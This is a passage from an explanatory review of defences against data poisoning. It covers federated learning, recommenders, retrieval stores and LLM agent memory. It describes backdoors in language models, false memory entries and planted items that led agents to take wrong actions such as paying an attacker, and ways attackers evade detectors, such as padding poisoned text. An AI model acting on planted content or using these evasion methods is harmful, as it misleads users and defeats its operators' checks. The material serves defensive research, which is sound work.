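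*Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested FLTrust in federated fine-tuning with ten devices. Without an attack, FLTrust's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of plain averaging. Backdoor attacks almost never succeeded until every device was malicious. The server never gave any device a score of zero, so it excluded no attackers, and the protection came from giving updates smaller weights and scaling them to equal length. In one test with false labels, the attack's success rate rose from 3% to 4% over the last ten of 50 rounds, and the test was too short to show whether it would level off.

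### When most of the data may be hostile

FLTrust can tolerate a hostile majority, and there is a similar result in theory. If half of the records are fake, they can be an exact copy of the honest half shifted to one side, so no calculation on the records alone can identify the honest half. A learner could still report both possibilities, and Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) showed in *Learning from Untrusted Data* how to use a few verified records to choose between such possibilities.

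Their work covers two problems. In list-decodable learning, the learner produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth. In semi-verified learning, the learner also has some records known to come from the honest distribution, and must give a single answer. If a share h of the records is honest, the list needs roughly 1/h candidates, because each false candidate needs a sizeable group of fake records to support it. Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m verified records, so doubling the length of the list adds only a constant number of records for the operator to verify.

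Consider estimating an average when each record contains 10,000 measurements and honest records have a standard deviation of σ in every direction. Leaving out constants, the best candidate is within

σ√(ln(2/h)/h)

of the true average. That is about 2.9σ if a quarter of the records are honest. A single verified record would typically be about 100σ away, and the operator would need to average about 1,200 of them to do as well without the untrusted data. If only 2% of the records are honest, the best candidate is within about 15σ, and about 43 verified records would do as well on their own.

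These results require the honest and verified records to come from the same distribution, which must have limited spread in every direction. There must also be enough honest records for the number of measurements. The loss must be convex, which excludes training a whole neural network. Even for a simple linear classifier, Charikar and colleagues' general limit is nearly useless, because a model that gives both classes equal odds already satisfies it. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) studies the problem for threshold classifiers when crowd workers supply the labels.

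*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) proves that a longer list can contain a more accurate candidate when the honest records follow a bell curve of known spread. If a quarter of the records are honest, getting within 0.5σ of the average takes a list of about 2,200 candidates and 31 verified records, according to the paper's formulas, again leaving out constants. Neither figure depends on how many measurements each record contains. However, the same formulas require more than e^2000 untrusted records, so the method works in principle but is not yet a usable defence.

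### A detector meant for any attack

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021, *De-Pois*) used trusted data to build a detector that works without knowledge of the attack or the model it protects. They trained a generator on the trusted records and used it to make similar artificial records until they had as many as the original training set. They then trained a "mimic model" on this enlarged set to score how well any record fits with clean data, and flagged records that scored more than 1.96 standard deviations below the enlarged set's average.

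De-Pois was tested on small photographs, handwritten digits, house prices and a simple two-class dataset of 862 records, using five attacks. For the four main attacks, with a trusted set equal to 20% of the training data, it correctly classified between 78% and 93% of records as clean or poisoned. Specialised defences did better against clean-label poison and the attack on house prices, while De-Pois did better against the other two. It worked across several attacks, which few detectors do. But the tests included no backdoor, no text or recommender data, and no attack designed with knowledge of De-Pois, so they do not show that it is "attack-agnostic".

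The trusted set was also much larger than FLTrust's, since 20% of the CIFAR-10 training data is 10,000 images. Reducing the trusted set from 5% of the training data to 0.5% lowered average accuracy from about 90% to 70%. Mixing some poison into the trusted set lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, and performance dropped quickly once more than 20% of that set was poisoned. De-Pois also did worse when the trusted set lacked some classes, because the generator could not produce examples of them.

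### Honest contributors who differ from the reference set

Source B in the earlier example would get no weight whether it was an attacker or a hospital with unusual patients. An honest phone whose update points away from the server's would also get no weight. *FedGuard* (2025) states that defences based on trusted data become much less effective when honest devices hold very different data. Choosing the reference set at random does not solve this, because a random sample can easily miss small groups. If a group supplies 2% of the honest records, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them.

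The operator can deliberately include records from small groups in the trusted set, or give each group its own reference set and model. Konstantinov and Lampert took the second approach with product reviews, so a source that was of little use for one product could still count for another. This answers the objection well where the groups are known and each can supply about 100 trusted records. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) describes an alternative for a single shared model, in which the server learns the devices' weights from a small trusted set while enforcing fairness constraints. But the operator cannot use a trusted set to detect harm to a group that is absent from it.

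The operator could also raise λ so that distant sources keep some influence. In the example, that gave B 18% of the weight. B would get the same weight if it were an attacker, so raising λ makes sense only if honest differences are more likely than poisoning, or if another defence limits the damage.

### Keeping the reference set clean

An attacker who can write to the reference set can change what the system treats as honest. Twenty poisoned records would be a small fraction of most training sets but a fifth of a 100-record reference set. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if somebody poisons its reference set, whether through data collected from the internet or through an insider.

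They reply that a set this small is easy to collect and label in-house. That is convincing for 100 handwritten digits, but less so for the 10,000 photographs that De-Pois used. The operator should create the records rather than pick good-looking ones from the untrusted data, because clean-label poison passes human inspection. Keeping the set secret seems less important. The adaptive attacker in the FLTrust tests knew the server's own update in every round, and the defence still kept the error close to normal.

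### When clean data could replace the rest

A reference set that is good enough to judge other data may be good enough to train on alone. FLTrust's clearly was not for handwritten digits, where training on the 100 reference records alone gave an error of 21%, compared with 5% when the devices also took part. On Amazon reviews, adding outside data reduced the error much less, from 30.1% to 28.9%, and an operator might reasonably decide that this gain was not worth the risk.

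*Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) notes that the error limits in semi-verified learning typically do not improve as the number of trusted records grows. An operator who keeps collecting trusted records will therefore eventually do better by training on them directly. The operator can check whether that point has arrived by training one model on the trusted set alone, which takes little compute because the set is small.

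### What could serve as the reference set

A trusted set is easiest to build for a classifier because each input has a correct label. Experts can label a few hundred new images, but the set must cover every class and the conditions in which people will use the system. A classifier with 1,000 classes would need at least 1,000 images, one per class, so its trusted set would no longer be small.

In a recommender, a hundred ratings by the operator's staff would mostly reflect the staff's taste. A better reference set for each user is that user's own past ratings, which the Influence Limiter also relies on. An honest rater with unusual taste would then lose influence only over users who do not share that taste. The average MovieLens-100k user has rated about as many films as each of Konstantinov and Lampert's reference sets had reviews, but a new user has no ratings.

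Fake accounts could also imitate a user's taste and promote one product. If an account has 100 ratings and only one is false, that rating adds at most 0.01 to its distance. The operator could instead collect a reference set of accounts known to belong to genuine customers and use it to look for fake ones. The set would have to include customers with many different tastes.

Cao and colleagues give one practical example for language models, in which Google asked employees to type on its Gboard phone keyboard to create a reference set for a model that predicts the next word. The task is narrow and has a clear answer, since the person either types the predicted word or does not. Even so, Google's employees may not write like the keyboard's other users.

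It is much less clear which 100 or even 100,000 documents could represent everything a language model should learn in pretraining. A reference set of encyclopedia articles would favour sources that resemble an encyclopedia over dialects, fiction and computer code. It would also give little protection against a backdoor. If 250 poisoned documents made up 1% of a large site's pages, they could add no more than 0.01 to the site's distance from the reference set, which would probably not contain the trigger.

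Fine-tuning is more promising because developers can write trusted example answers for the tasks they care about. They can also make their own comparisons between answers and use them to weight paid raters. This would expose raters who choose carelessly or reverse most of their preferences. But it would probably miss the fake accounts in the previous section that lied about only one company, because if 1% of an account's comparisons are false, that adds at most 0.01 to its distance. To catch them, the developer would have to guess the company in advance and make trusted comparisons about it.

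## Trust labels on sources in language models and agent memory

A trusted reference set can reveal only the kinds of harm that its own records cover. An operator can avoid this limitation by ignoring a record's content and looking only at the channel it came through. A trust label records that channel. For example, the software around an AI agent might label the user's own messages as trusted, and text from web pages, emails and outside tools as untrusted.

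The software can assign a label without judging whether the text is true, because it knows which channel delivered it. However convincing the wording of a web page is, it doesn't change the label. But the label is weak evidence about any one record, since an untrusted email may contain a supplier's correct bank details and a trusted user may misremember a date. In the running example, an agent that consults 1,000 outside sources would label all of them untrusted, which distinguishes them from the user but doesn't help the agent tell the attacker's 20 sources from the 980 honest ones.

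A developer can use labels during training to exclude untrusted records, give them less weight, or show the model where each record came from. After training, changing a label has no effect on the model. In a retrieval store or an agent's memory, the software can keep the label beside each entry and check it every time it retrieves the entry.

### Labels in training data

Excluding untrusted text from pretraining would require the developer to decide which web domains to trust, and would discard a lot of unpoisoned text. Giving untrusted text less weight is a compromise. If the developer showed the model each untrusted page a tenth as often, a backdoor that needs about 250 poisoned documents might need 2,500.

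A third possibility is to attach a tag to each record and let the model work out which tags to rely on. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether models can do this:

1. They invented aliases for famous people and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about them. The data also contained definitions stating whom each alias stood for, and each definition included one of two random strings as a tag. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other always contradicted them.
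2. They fine-tuned the model again on definitions of new aliases, this time without any questions or answers. All of these definitions were correct, so the tags were the only clue to their reliability.
3. They asked the model about the new aliases. It answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag.

The model had therefore learned more from text that looked reliable, although nobody had told it what the tags meant. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs, and it was greater in larger models. When the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did even better with definitions that carried a tag it had never seen, which is hard to explain. It may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable tag.

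Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found that when the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with that tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag. This is a concern for using tags against poisoning, because an attacker who slipped a few false records into a reputable source could benefit from that source's reputation. The researchers also warn that falsehoods common enough to support one another might easily poison a model that learns this way.

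Later work has tried tags in pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting each page's web address before its text made training more efficient for models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial languages, tags made models worse at some tasks because the models became less able to infer from a short passage what kind of text it was.

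Those benefits and drawbacks concern ordinary performance. It is hard to find a published test of whether source tags, or weighting sources by trust, make pretraining more resistant to poisoned data.

### False statements that content filters accept

There is more evidence about labels in agent memory. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested them in Aegis, an open-source memory system made by the author's company. Most of the results are unfavourable to Aegis, so the conflict of interest is less of a concern.

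The tests used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions whose answers are buried in long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, the memory held about 250 exchanges. The software retrieved the 15 highest-ranked exchanges, and a language model answered from those. Karunanidhi then added three false exchanges per question, 360 in all, or 1.2% of the store. These were written in ordinary sentences, such as one that said a user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20.

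Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The false exchanges used the same wording as the questions, so one of them ranked first every time, and together they took up 20% of the retrieved text.

Aegis also screens everything before storing it. In a separate test, this filter caught 83% of the malicious instructions hidden in other text, but it blocked none of the 360 false exchanges. Hidden instructions have a recognisable form, but a false number of playlists looks just like a true one, so the filter could catch it only if it already had the correct number.

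Examining documents in groups may not help either. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, studied attacks in which several individually unremarkable documents together dominate the search results for one question. In their tests, ten such documents filled all ten places in the results, and the model repeated the attacker's claim for 88% of the targeted questions. A vote among retrieved passages, as in RobustRAG, would then count only the attacker's passages.

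Pathak and Sharma proved a limit on any filter that sees only the incoming documents and a fixed set of reference questions:

share of attacks caught − share of honest batches flagged ≤ D

D is the total variation distance, which is 0 if attacks and honest batches look exactly alike and 1 if they never do. The proof does not show that D is small, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart. It caught only 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate.

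That figure depends heavily on the honest documents used for comparison. The classifier separated attacks perfectly from ordinary uploads, but failed to separate them from batches meant to represent honest uploads on obscure subjects. The researchers made these batches by moving the numerical representations of real documents to where an attack would be. The filter is therefore more likely to work in a store that rarely receives uploads on obscure subjects.

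The limit does not apply to trust labels, because a label contains information that is not in the documents. Pathak and Sharma did not test labels, and they note that stores open to the public usually have no way to check who is contributing. They tested a detector that monitors which questions retrieve new documents. It caught every attack with a 1% false alarm rate, but they expect it to do worse if attackers adapt to it.

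### Why an added penalty becomes exclusion

If false statements get into the store, the software can still use their labels when it decides what to retrieve. Aegis does this by adding a trust term to each entry's score:

score = (relevance weight × relevance) + (trust weight × trust) + other terms

Relevance measures how similar an entry is to the question, up to a maximum of 1. Trust is 0 for untrusted text and 0.7 for ordinary conversation with the user. An untrusted entry therefore loses 0.7 times the trust weight compared with the user's own words. Dividing that penalty by the relevance weight gives the extra relevance the entry needs to make up for it. Karunanidhi tested two settings:

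| | As shipped | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance weight | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Trust weight | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Penalty for untrusted text | 0.105 | 0.245 |
| Extra relevance needed to overcome it | 0.175 | 0.544 |

The false exchanges scored 0.32 higher on relevance than the genuine evidence. Under the shipped setting, this gave them a weighted advantage of 0.60 × 0.32 = 0.192, far more than the penalty of 0.105, so the model answered only two more of the 120 questions correctly than with no defence. Under the strengthened setting, the weighted advantage was 0.45 × 0.32 = 0.144, less than the penalty of 0.245. False exchanges then ranked first for only 2% of questions, and accuracy rose to 47.5%.

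All of the untrusted text in this test was poison, so the label identified poison unrealistically well. Karunanidhi therefore built two more stores. One contained the same poison, plus enough harmless text to make up about 94% of the untrusted text. The other contained no poison, but the evidence needed to answer the questions was untrusted.

| Contents of the store | Accuracy without trust weighting | Accuracy with the strengthened setting |
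|---|---|---|
| Poison is the only untrusted text | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| Untrusted text is mostly harmless | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The needed evidence is untrusted, with no poison | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70% is a best case, because none of the harmless untrusted text contained answers and removing it also removed distractions. When the answers were in the untrusted text, the software retrieved none of the evidence for any question. The model usually replied that it didn't know, which is safer than giving a wrong answer, but the memory had become useless. An attacker could exploit this by getting genuine information labelled as untrusted.

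The reason is that relevance can add at most 0.45 to an entry's score, and the penalty is more than half of that. Leaving out the other terms, an untrusted email that answers the question perfectly, with a relevance of 1, scores 0.45. A loosely related remark by the user, with a relevance of 0.5, scores 0.225 + 0.245 = 0.47 and ranks above it. If the store contains 15 such remarks, they fill all 15 places, and a penalty meant as a mild preference for trusted text excludes all untrusted text.

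The ban also blocked honest text more completely than poison. In the original test, false exchanges still made up 8.8% of the retrieved text under the strengthened setting, presumably because they matched the questions so closely. The honest evidence did not match as closely, and none of it was retrieved.

Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight would work, since any weight strong enough to stop an attacker who can write relevant text would also shut out honest outsiders. Two settings are weak evidence for that. A weight just strong enough to offset an advantage of 0.32 might have preserved more of the evidence. However, this poison came from a single attempt with no tuning, and a determined attacker could probably make it more relevant, which would again require a stronger weight.

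### Capping the share of untrusted text

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the penalty with a cap on how much of the retrieved text may be untrusted. An attacker could not get past the cap by making text more relevant, and legitimate outside text could keep its reserved places no matter how much trusted text there was. Karunanidhi did not build or test the cap.

The figures from the first test suggest that the cap would have to be low. A cap of 20% would allow three untrusted entries among 15. That is how many poisoned entries there were when accuracy fell to 30%, so the cap would have had no effect. A cap of one entry would have kept out two of the three false exchanges, but the third would still have taken the only untrusted place, ahead of any honest outside evidence. The cap would help most on questions that the attacker had not targeted, where outside evidence could still reach the model.

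A cap could be more useful combined with a vote. RobustRAG's guarantee depends on how many retrieved passages are poisoned, and a cap would limit that number as long as the labels were correct. If at most three of 15 passages were untrusted and the model answered from each passage separately, the attacker could corrupt at most three answers. But the vote would also overrule a legitimate outside source if no other source contained the answer.

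*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) limits how long unchecked text remains available instead of how much of it the model sees. Searches can find a new document within three milliseconds, but the system hides it if no check has approved it by a deadline. When the checks fell behind, the deadline cut the median number of poisoned retrievals from 34 to 7. Checking every document first would have prevented this exposure, but honest documents would have taken 6.3 seconds to appear.

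The deadline doesn't help if the check approves a poisoned document. Xu and colleagues require the check to examine content as well as source, because an attacker may have taken over a source the operator trusts.

### How a label can get lost

Penalties and caps both rely on correct labels, and an agent may lose a label while organising its own memory. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways untrusted text can come to look trusted, and calls this laundering. An agent may summarise a web page in its own words, so the summary looks like the agent's own note. A trusted tool may repeat something from an untrusted source. Several untrusted records may repeat the same claim and seem to confirm one another. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with summaries, which can keep a harmful suggestion while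 losing the sign of where it came from.

Louck's remedy is to fix the origin of each entry when the software writes it:

- The software takes the origin from the channel and never from the wording.
- Anything that an agent or tool derives from untrusted text is also untrusted.
- If an action depends on an untrusted value, such as an account number for a payment, the software allows it only when two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action.

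Louck used a computer to check every state that a small version of this system, with three memory entries and two sessions, could reach. Untrusted text could not cause an action without the required confirmation in any of these states. The argument for larger systems was done partly by hand.

In tests with eight language models, laundered text caused the action the attacker wanted in 68% of trials when the defence scored the content of each entry. The rate was 47% when the defence tracked each entry's sources but could lose track of them, and zero with Louck's method. These results depend on each entry being labelled correctly when it is written. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the software will label the tool's output as trusted, although requiring two sources limits the damage.

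The method protects an agent's actions but not its answers. It would stop the agent from paying an attacker's account, but the agent could still repeat an untrusted claim in conversation, such as telling the user that they had 15 playlists. Louck found that biased answers remained common.

### Showing labels to the model or enforcing them

An operator could also show the model the labels and rely on it to be careful. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared this with enforcement by the surrounding software. Six models each worked through 60 simulated sessions of office tasks, such as paying invoices, after reading documents that contained 150 planted items in all. The table shows how often a planted item later caused a wrong action.

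| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Showing the labels was nearly enough for four of the models. In all 990 cases where a model could see both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, it used the trusted one. The failures came when no trusted entry was available. Llama then acted on the untrusted entry almost every time, while Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku always asked the user instead. An operator who relies on showing labels would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

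Under enforcement, the remaining 5% for Llama came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. The figure rose to 15% when the user approved half of them. The defence therefore depends on how carefully the user reads the requests, and people who see many of them may stop reading.

Enforcement also reduced the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without involving the user when nobody was attacking. It fell to 86% for every model, from between 89% and 100%. The first time an action depended on a genuine fact from outside, such as a supplier's new account number, the agent needed one exchange with the user. The software then stored the fact as the user's own statement. These exchanges were far less damaging than the penalty in Aegis, which made such facts impossible to retrieve. But the simulated user always knew the right answer, and a real user might repeat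 the account number from the attacker's email.

Treating everything derived from untrusted text as untrusted can also damage good information. When Motwani showed labels without enforcing them, the software sometimes merged the user's own statement with an untrusted note on the same subject. The merged entry became untrusted and later expired, so careful models asked the user for the same detail again. Gemini completed 70% of requests without help in this setup and 86% under enforcement, which kept trusted and untrusted entries separate.

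The planted texts in this study were simple and did not adapt to the defence. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested harder cases in *MemPoison*. They found that checks made when a record is written to memory often miss poison that is spread over several records or stays dormant until a particular situation triggers it. According to Motwani, *MemPoison* also found that giving less weight to unreliable sources did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks but left most of the dormant poison in place. Enforcement might do better against dormant poison because it checks the label when the agent is about to act, however long the entry has been in memory.

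### How labels differ from earned trust

In recommenders that track conduct, an account gains influence by improving predictions and loses it by making them worse. A trust label depends only on the channel, so an attacker cannot raise it by behaving well for a year or by opening more accounts. Honest sources cannot raise their labels either. A website that has been right for ten years remains as untrusted as a new one, and a trusted tool that starts supplying false information keeps its label until somebody notices.

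Some agent memories instead base trust on an agent's past behaviour. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system that gives a trust score to each agent that writes to a shared memory. The score rises with consistent writing and falls when the agent contradicts established facts or writes in unusual bursts, and the system blocks agents that score below 0.3. In simulations by the system's designer, honest agents ended with scores of about 0.95 and a malicious one with 0.05. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations before turning hostile fell from 0.90 to 0.25.

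These signals are weaker than the feedback in a recommender. A false account number for a new supplier contradicts nothing in memory, so the agent that wrote it might lose no trust. The system also scores the agent that writes an entry, so if an honest agent summarised a poisoned web page, the poison would get that agent's high trust score. Louck counts this system among those that laundering can defeat.

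An operator could combine the two by using a source's label to cap its influence and its record to decide how much influence it gets within that cap. A recommender could similarly set a higher cap for ratings from confirmed purchases.

Labels also make it easier to clean up after an attack if they name the specific source, not just its level of trust. When Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item, no planted items remained in the labelled memories. Without labels, between 67% and 93% of the saved items survived, because the agents' notes did not record their source documents. The test did not measure how much genuine information was also removed. Some probably was, because once an agent had read a document, the software labelled everything the agent wrote in the rest of that session as coming from that document.

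## How to test whether a defence works in a new system

Researchers have tested most defences only on the kind of system they were designed for, so an operator who wants to use one on a different system has to test it there. The operator should fix the defence's settings before the test and use attacks that work on the new system, including at least one adaptive attack, which is designed to get past this defence. The operator should also compare the result with runs that leave out the attack, the defence or both.

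### The four runs

| | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Normal performance | Harm the attack does |
| Defence | Cost of the defence when nobody attacks | Harm that remains |

Suppose a product appears on 1% of recommendation lists normally, 5% under attack, and 2% under attack with a defence. The attack added four percentage points and the defence removed three of them, so it prevented 75% of the harm:

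harm prevented = (undefended − defended) ÷ (undefended − clean)

Without the clean run, the operator would see only a fall from 5% to 2% and might conclude that the defence prevented 60% of the harm. Without the undefended run, the 2% could just mean that the attack doesn't work on this system.

The clean run has to use an unpoisoned model. *Critical-CoT* (2026) presents a defence against backdoors that corrupt a language model's step-by-step reasoning. One backdoored model solved 3.6% of a set of school maths problems under attack and 74.4% otherwise. The defence raised its score under attack to 72.4%, close to its score without the attack. However, the attacker's fine-tuning had also damaged the model's general reasoning, which the defence could not repair. Comparing the defended model with the poisoned one doesn't reveal that damage.

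The choice of data and attack can also make a defence look better than it is. Levine and Feizi's voting guarantee, for instance, was far stronger on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, than on the CIFAR-10 photographs. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning. About 30% used only MNIST, which is naturally hard to poison, and 40% used simple attacks. Khan and colleagues re-examined three of the defences and found that such choices had led to wrong conclusions about robustness.

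Using an adaptive attack also matters, because the filters that Koh and colleagues tested stopped older attacks but not attacks designed to get past them.

### False alarms when poison is rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 4% of honest ones. In the running example, it flags 19 of the 20 fake accounts and about 39 of the 980 honest ones. About 33% of the flagged accounts are fake, and an operator could check all 58 by hand.

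Suppose the same detector examines a million documents, of which 100, or 0.01%, are poisoned. It catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 39,996 clean documents. Only 0.24% of the flagged documents are poisoned, so a reviewer would have to read about 420 of them to find one that was. The detector's error rates are the same as before, but it is useless for deciding which documents to inspect or which contributors to ban.

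The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = cp ÷ [cp + f(1 − p)]

where p is the poisoned share of the data, c is the share of poison the detector catches, and f is the share of clean records it wrongly flags. If p were 20%, 86% of the same detector's alarms would be right. A test with that much poison can therefore make a detector look far more useful than it would be on a web crawl.

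For half of the alarms to be right when 0.01% of documents are poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 10,500. Even if it raised no false alarms during testing, the operator would need to test about 30,000 clean documents to be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below one in 10,000.

Larger datasets make this problem worse. Souly and colleagues found that a simple backdoor needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset is. As the dataset grows, the poisoned share therefore falls and a smaller share of alarms are correct, but the attack remains just as dangerous.

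An operator could still skip the checking and delete everything the detector flags. That would remove 4% of the clean data, which might be acceptable if those records are redundant, but less acceptable if they include most of the documents in a rare language.

### Good rankings and bad decisions

Most detectors give each record a score, and the operator blocks records that score above some cut-off. Researchers often summarise the scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned record scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC measures how well the detector ranks records, but not whether the operator's cut-off is in the right place.

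In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested ten defences that check the documents a search returns before a language model reads them. Three were versions of the researchers' own detector. The tests used four kinds of attack and four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, covering general knowledge, medicine, finance and law. Each collection had 40 test questions, and for each question every defence judged the same ten retrieved documents.

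On the medical collection, the researchers' own detector at first caught every poisoned document. But those documents were much shorter than the genuine ones, and a rule based only on length did equally well. When the researchers padded the poisoned documents to a normal length with meaningless shuffled words, their detector missed 98.6% of them, although its AUROC was still 0.953.

The detector had learned to treat short documents as suspicious. Padding pushed nearly all the poisoned documents below the cut-off, although most still scored higher than the clean ones. With a new cut-off that wrongly blocked 5% of clean documents, the detector would have missed 32.1% of the poison. Removing length from its inputs worked much better, reducing the share missed to 2.6% in a related test. But when the researchers also removed the other obvious clue, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, and no cut-off could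 have helped.

That other clue was the target question, which a widely used attack includes word for word in every poisoned passage. A filter can therefore do well just by looking for the question. Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the original attack's passages for the general-knowledge collection, and the search still found 93% of them. The table compares a rule that looks only for the question with three published defences. RAGuard judges passages individually, while RAGDefender and the first stage of TrustRAG look for groups of similar passages.

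| Defence | Poison missed, question included | Poison missed, question deleted | Clean documents blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that looks for the question | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5%, 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |

The last two did better partly because the attack plants five similar passages for each question. They could not use that similarity to detect an attack that planted only one. On the financial collection, TrustRAG's first stage missed only 0.9% of the poison, but it also blocked 66.5% of the clean documents.

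Kumar and Sahaym then checked 21 published evaluations of such defences. At least eight used poison that contained the question, and five used poison with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. In one of these, the clean passages were all 100 words long and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so counting words gave an AUROC of 0.999. Twelve of the 21 did not report how many clean documents the defence blocked at the cut-off it used.

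The study is small, and the researchers generated most of the poison from published templates, which may make it easier to detect than a real attacker's text. They also rebuilt most of the published defences. In an earlier draft, one of these, DRS, blocked 94.5% of clean medical documents. The fault was in their version, which estimated how clean documents vary in 384 dimensions from only 199 examples. With enough examples, it blocked 3.5% of clean documents but still missed 70% of the poison.

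Anyone adapting a defence to a new system could make a similar mistake and wrongly conclude that the defence doesn't transfer. It helps to test the adapted version on an attack it should catch, as Draganov and colleagues did with two of their filters.

### What a perfect score against one attack establishes

In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) developed four detectors for an attack that lowers the accuracy of simple classifiers. They noticed that its poisoned images lie unusually close together, near the average image of the class under attack. One detector flags images whose nearest neighbours are very close. Another flags images labelled as one class that lie near the average of the other.

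Both detectors correctly classified every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image as clean or poisoned. They were over 99% accurate on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs. These results show that the published attack leaves an obvious trace in such images, which can be detected with little computation. An operator who expects this attack on similar data has good reason to use one of the detectors.

But the tests made the task easier than it would be in practice. About 20% of the data were poisoned, and the main experiments used only two classes at a time, such as aeroplanes and ships. The second detector also has to be given the class the attacker is imitating and the label on the poisoned examples. The number of combinations to try rises from two with two classes to 90 with ten.

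Gulciftci and Gursoy also chose the cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy, which requires knowing which images are poisoned. The neighbour detector was perfect with a cut-off distance of about 3 to 5. Lower cut-offs missed poisoned images, and higher ones caused more false alarms. Because these are distances between images, the same values would be meaningless for film ratings or text.

Even with a new cut-off, the idea behind the detector might not transfer, because honest records can also be close together. Examples include near-identical web pages and new users who have all rated the same two popular films. The researchers expect the detector to perform poorly when honest records are densely packed. They did not test other attacks or an attacker who tries to avoid detection, and suggest both for future work.

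A third detector shows how much the share of poison affects the results. It compares the labels of a record's nearest neighbours with those of a wider group. On MNIST it caught all the poison, and 55% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Judging by the published figures, it also flagged about a fifth of the clean images. If it performed the same way on data with 2% poison, only about 9% of the images it flagged would be poisoned.

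### Attacks that carry over between recommenders

A defence can also look effective because the attack doesn't suit the system. Attackers seldom know which algorithm a shop or streaming service uses, so they design their fake accounts using a stand-in recommender. These accounts often work less well on the real one. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore designs the accounts to work on a range of possible recommenders.

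One study tested a new attack on five recommenders and three datasets. On MovieLens-1M, which had 6,014 users after processing, the attacker used about 60 fake accounts to promote five films. With no attack, 2.9% of users of a recommender called BPR had at least one of those films in their top 20 recommendations. An older attack raised this to only 3.3%, while the new one raised it to 4.3%. A defence tested against the older attack would therefore have had little harm to prevent.

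Xie and colleagues then tried three existing defences on BPR and LightGCN, a recommender based on a graph neural network. PCA detects and removes fake accounts. APT adds its own fake accounts to make the recommender more robust, and PamaCF trains the recommender to withstand small disturbances adjusted to each user. The table shows the share of users with a promoted film in their top ten.

| Attack and defence | BPR | LightGCN |
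|---|---|---|
| Older attack, no defence | 1.25% | 1.86% |
| New attack, no defence | 1.81% | 2.59% |
| New attack, PCA | 1.62% | 2.41% |
| New attack, APT | 1.54% | 2.53% |
| New attack, PamaCF | 1.46% | 2.16% |

All three defences reduced the harm from the new attack, but it still did more harm against each of them than the older attack did with no defence. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other older attacks and their improved versions. In 17 of the 18 combinations of attack, defence and recommender, the improved attack did more harm with the defence in place than the older version did without it.

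The comparison of defences doesn't include a run without poisoning, so it doesn't directly show how much harm each defence prevented. But Xie and colleagues report elsewhere that the older attack raised the top-ten rate by 16% on BPR and 22% on LightGCN, which implies rates of about 1.1% and 1.5% without poisoning. If those estimates are right, PamaCF prevented a little under half of the harm on BPR and about 40% on LightGCN. APT prevented more than a third on BPR but only about 6% on LightGCN, so even moving a defence from one recommender to another can make it much less useful.

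PCA may have done little partly because the new attack's fake accounts were harder to tell from real ones. In a plot of LightGCN's internal representations, the older attack's accounts formed tight clusters, while the new ones were scattered among real users. The attacker in these tests had the advantage of access to the real users' data, which Xie and colleagues argue is realistic because attackers can collect such data from public profiles.

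### What each measure misses

Attack success, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, can be low even when the system no longer works. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's own code on the top five passages for each of 100 questions. For most questions, all five passages had been poisoned. The code removed 99% of the poisoned passages, but it left the language model with no passages for 84 of the questions.

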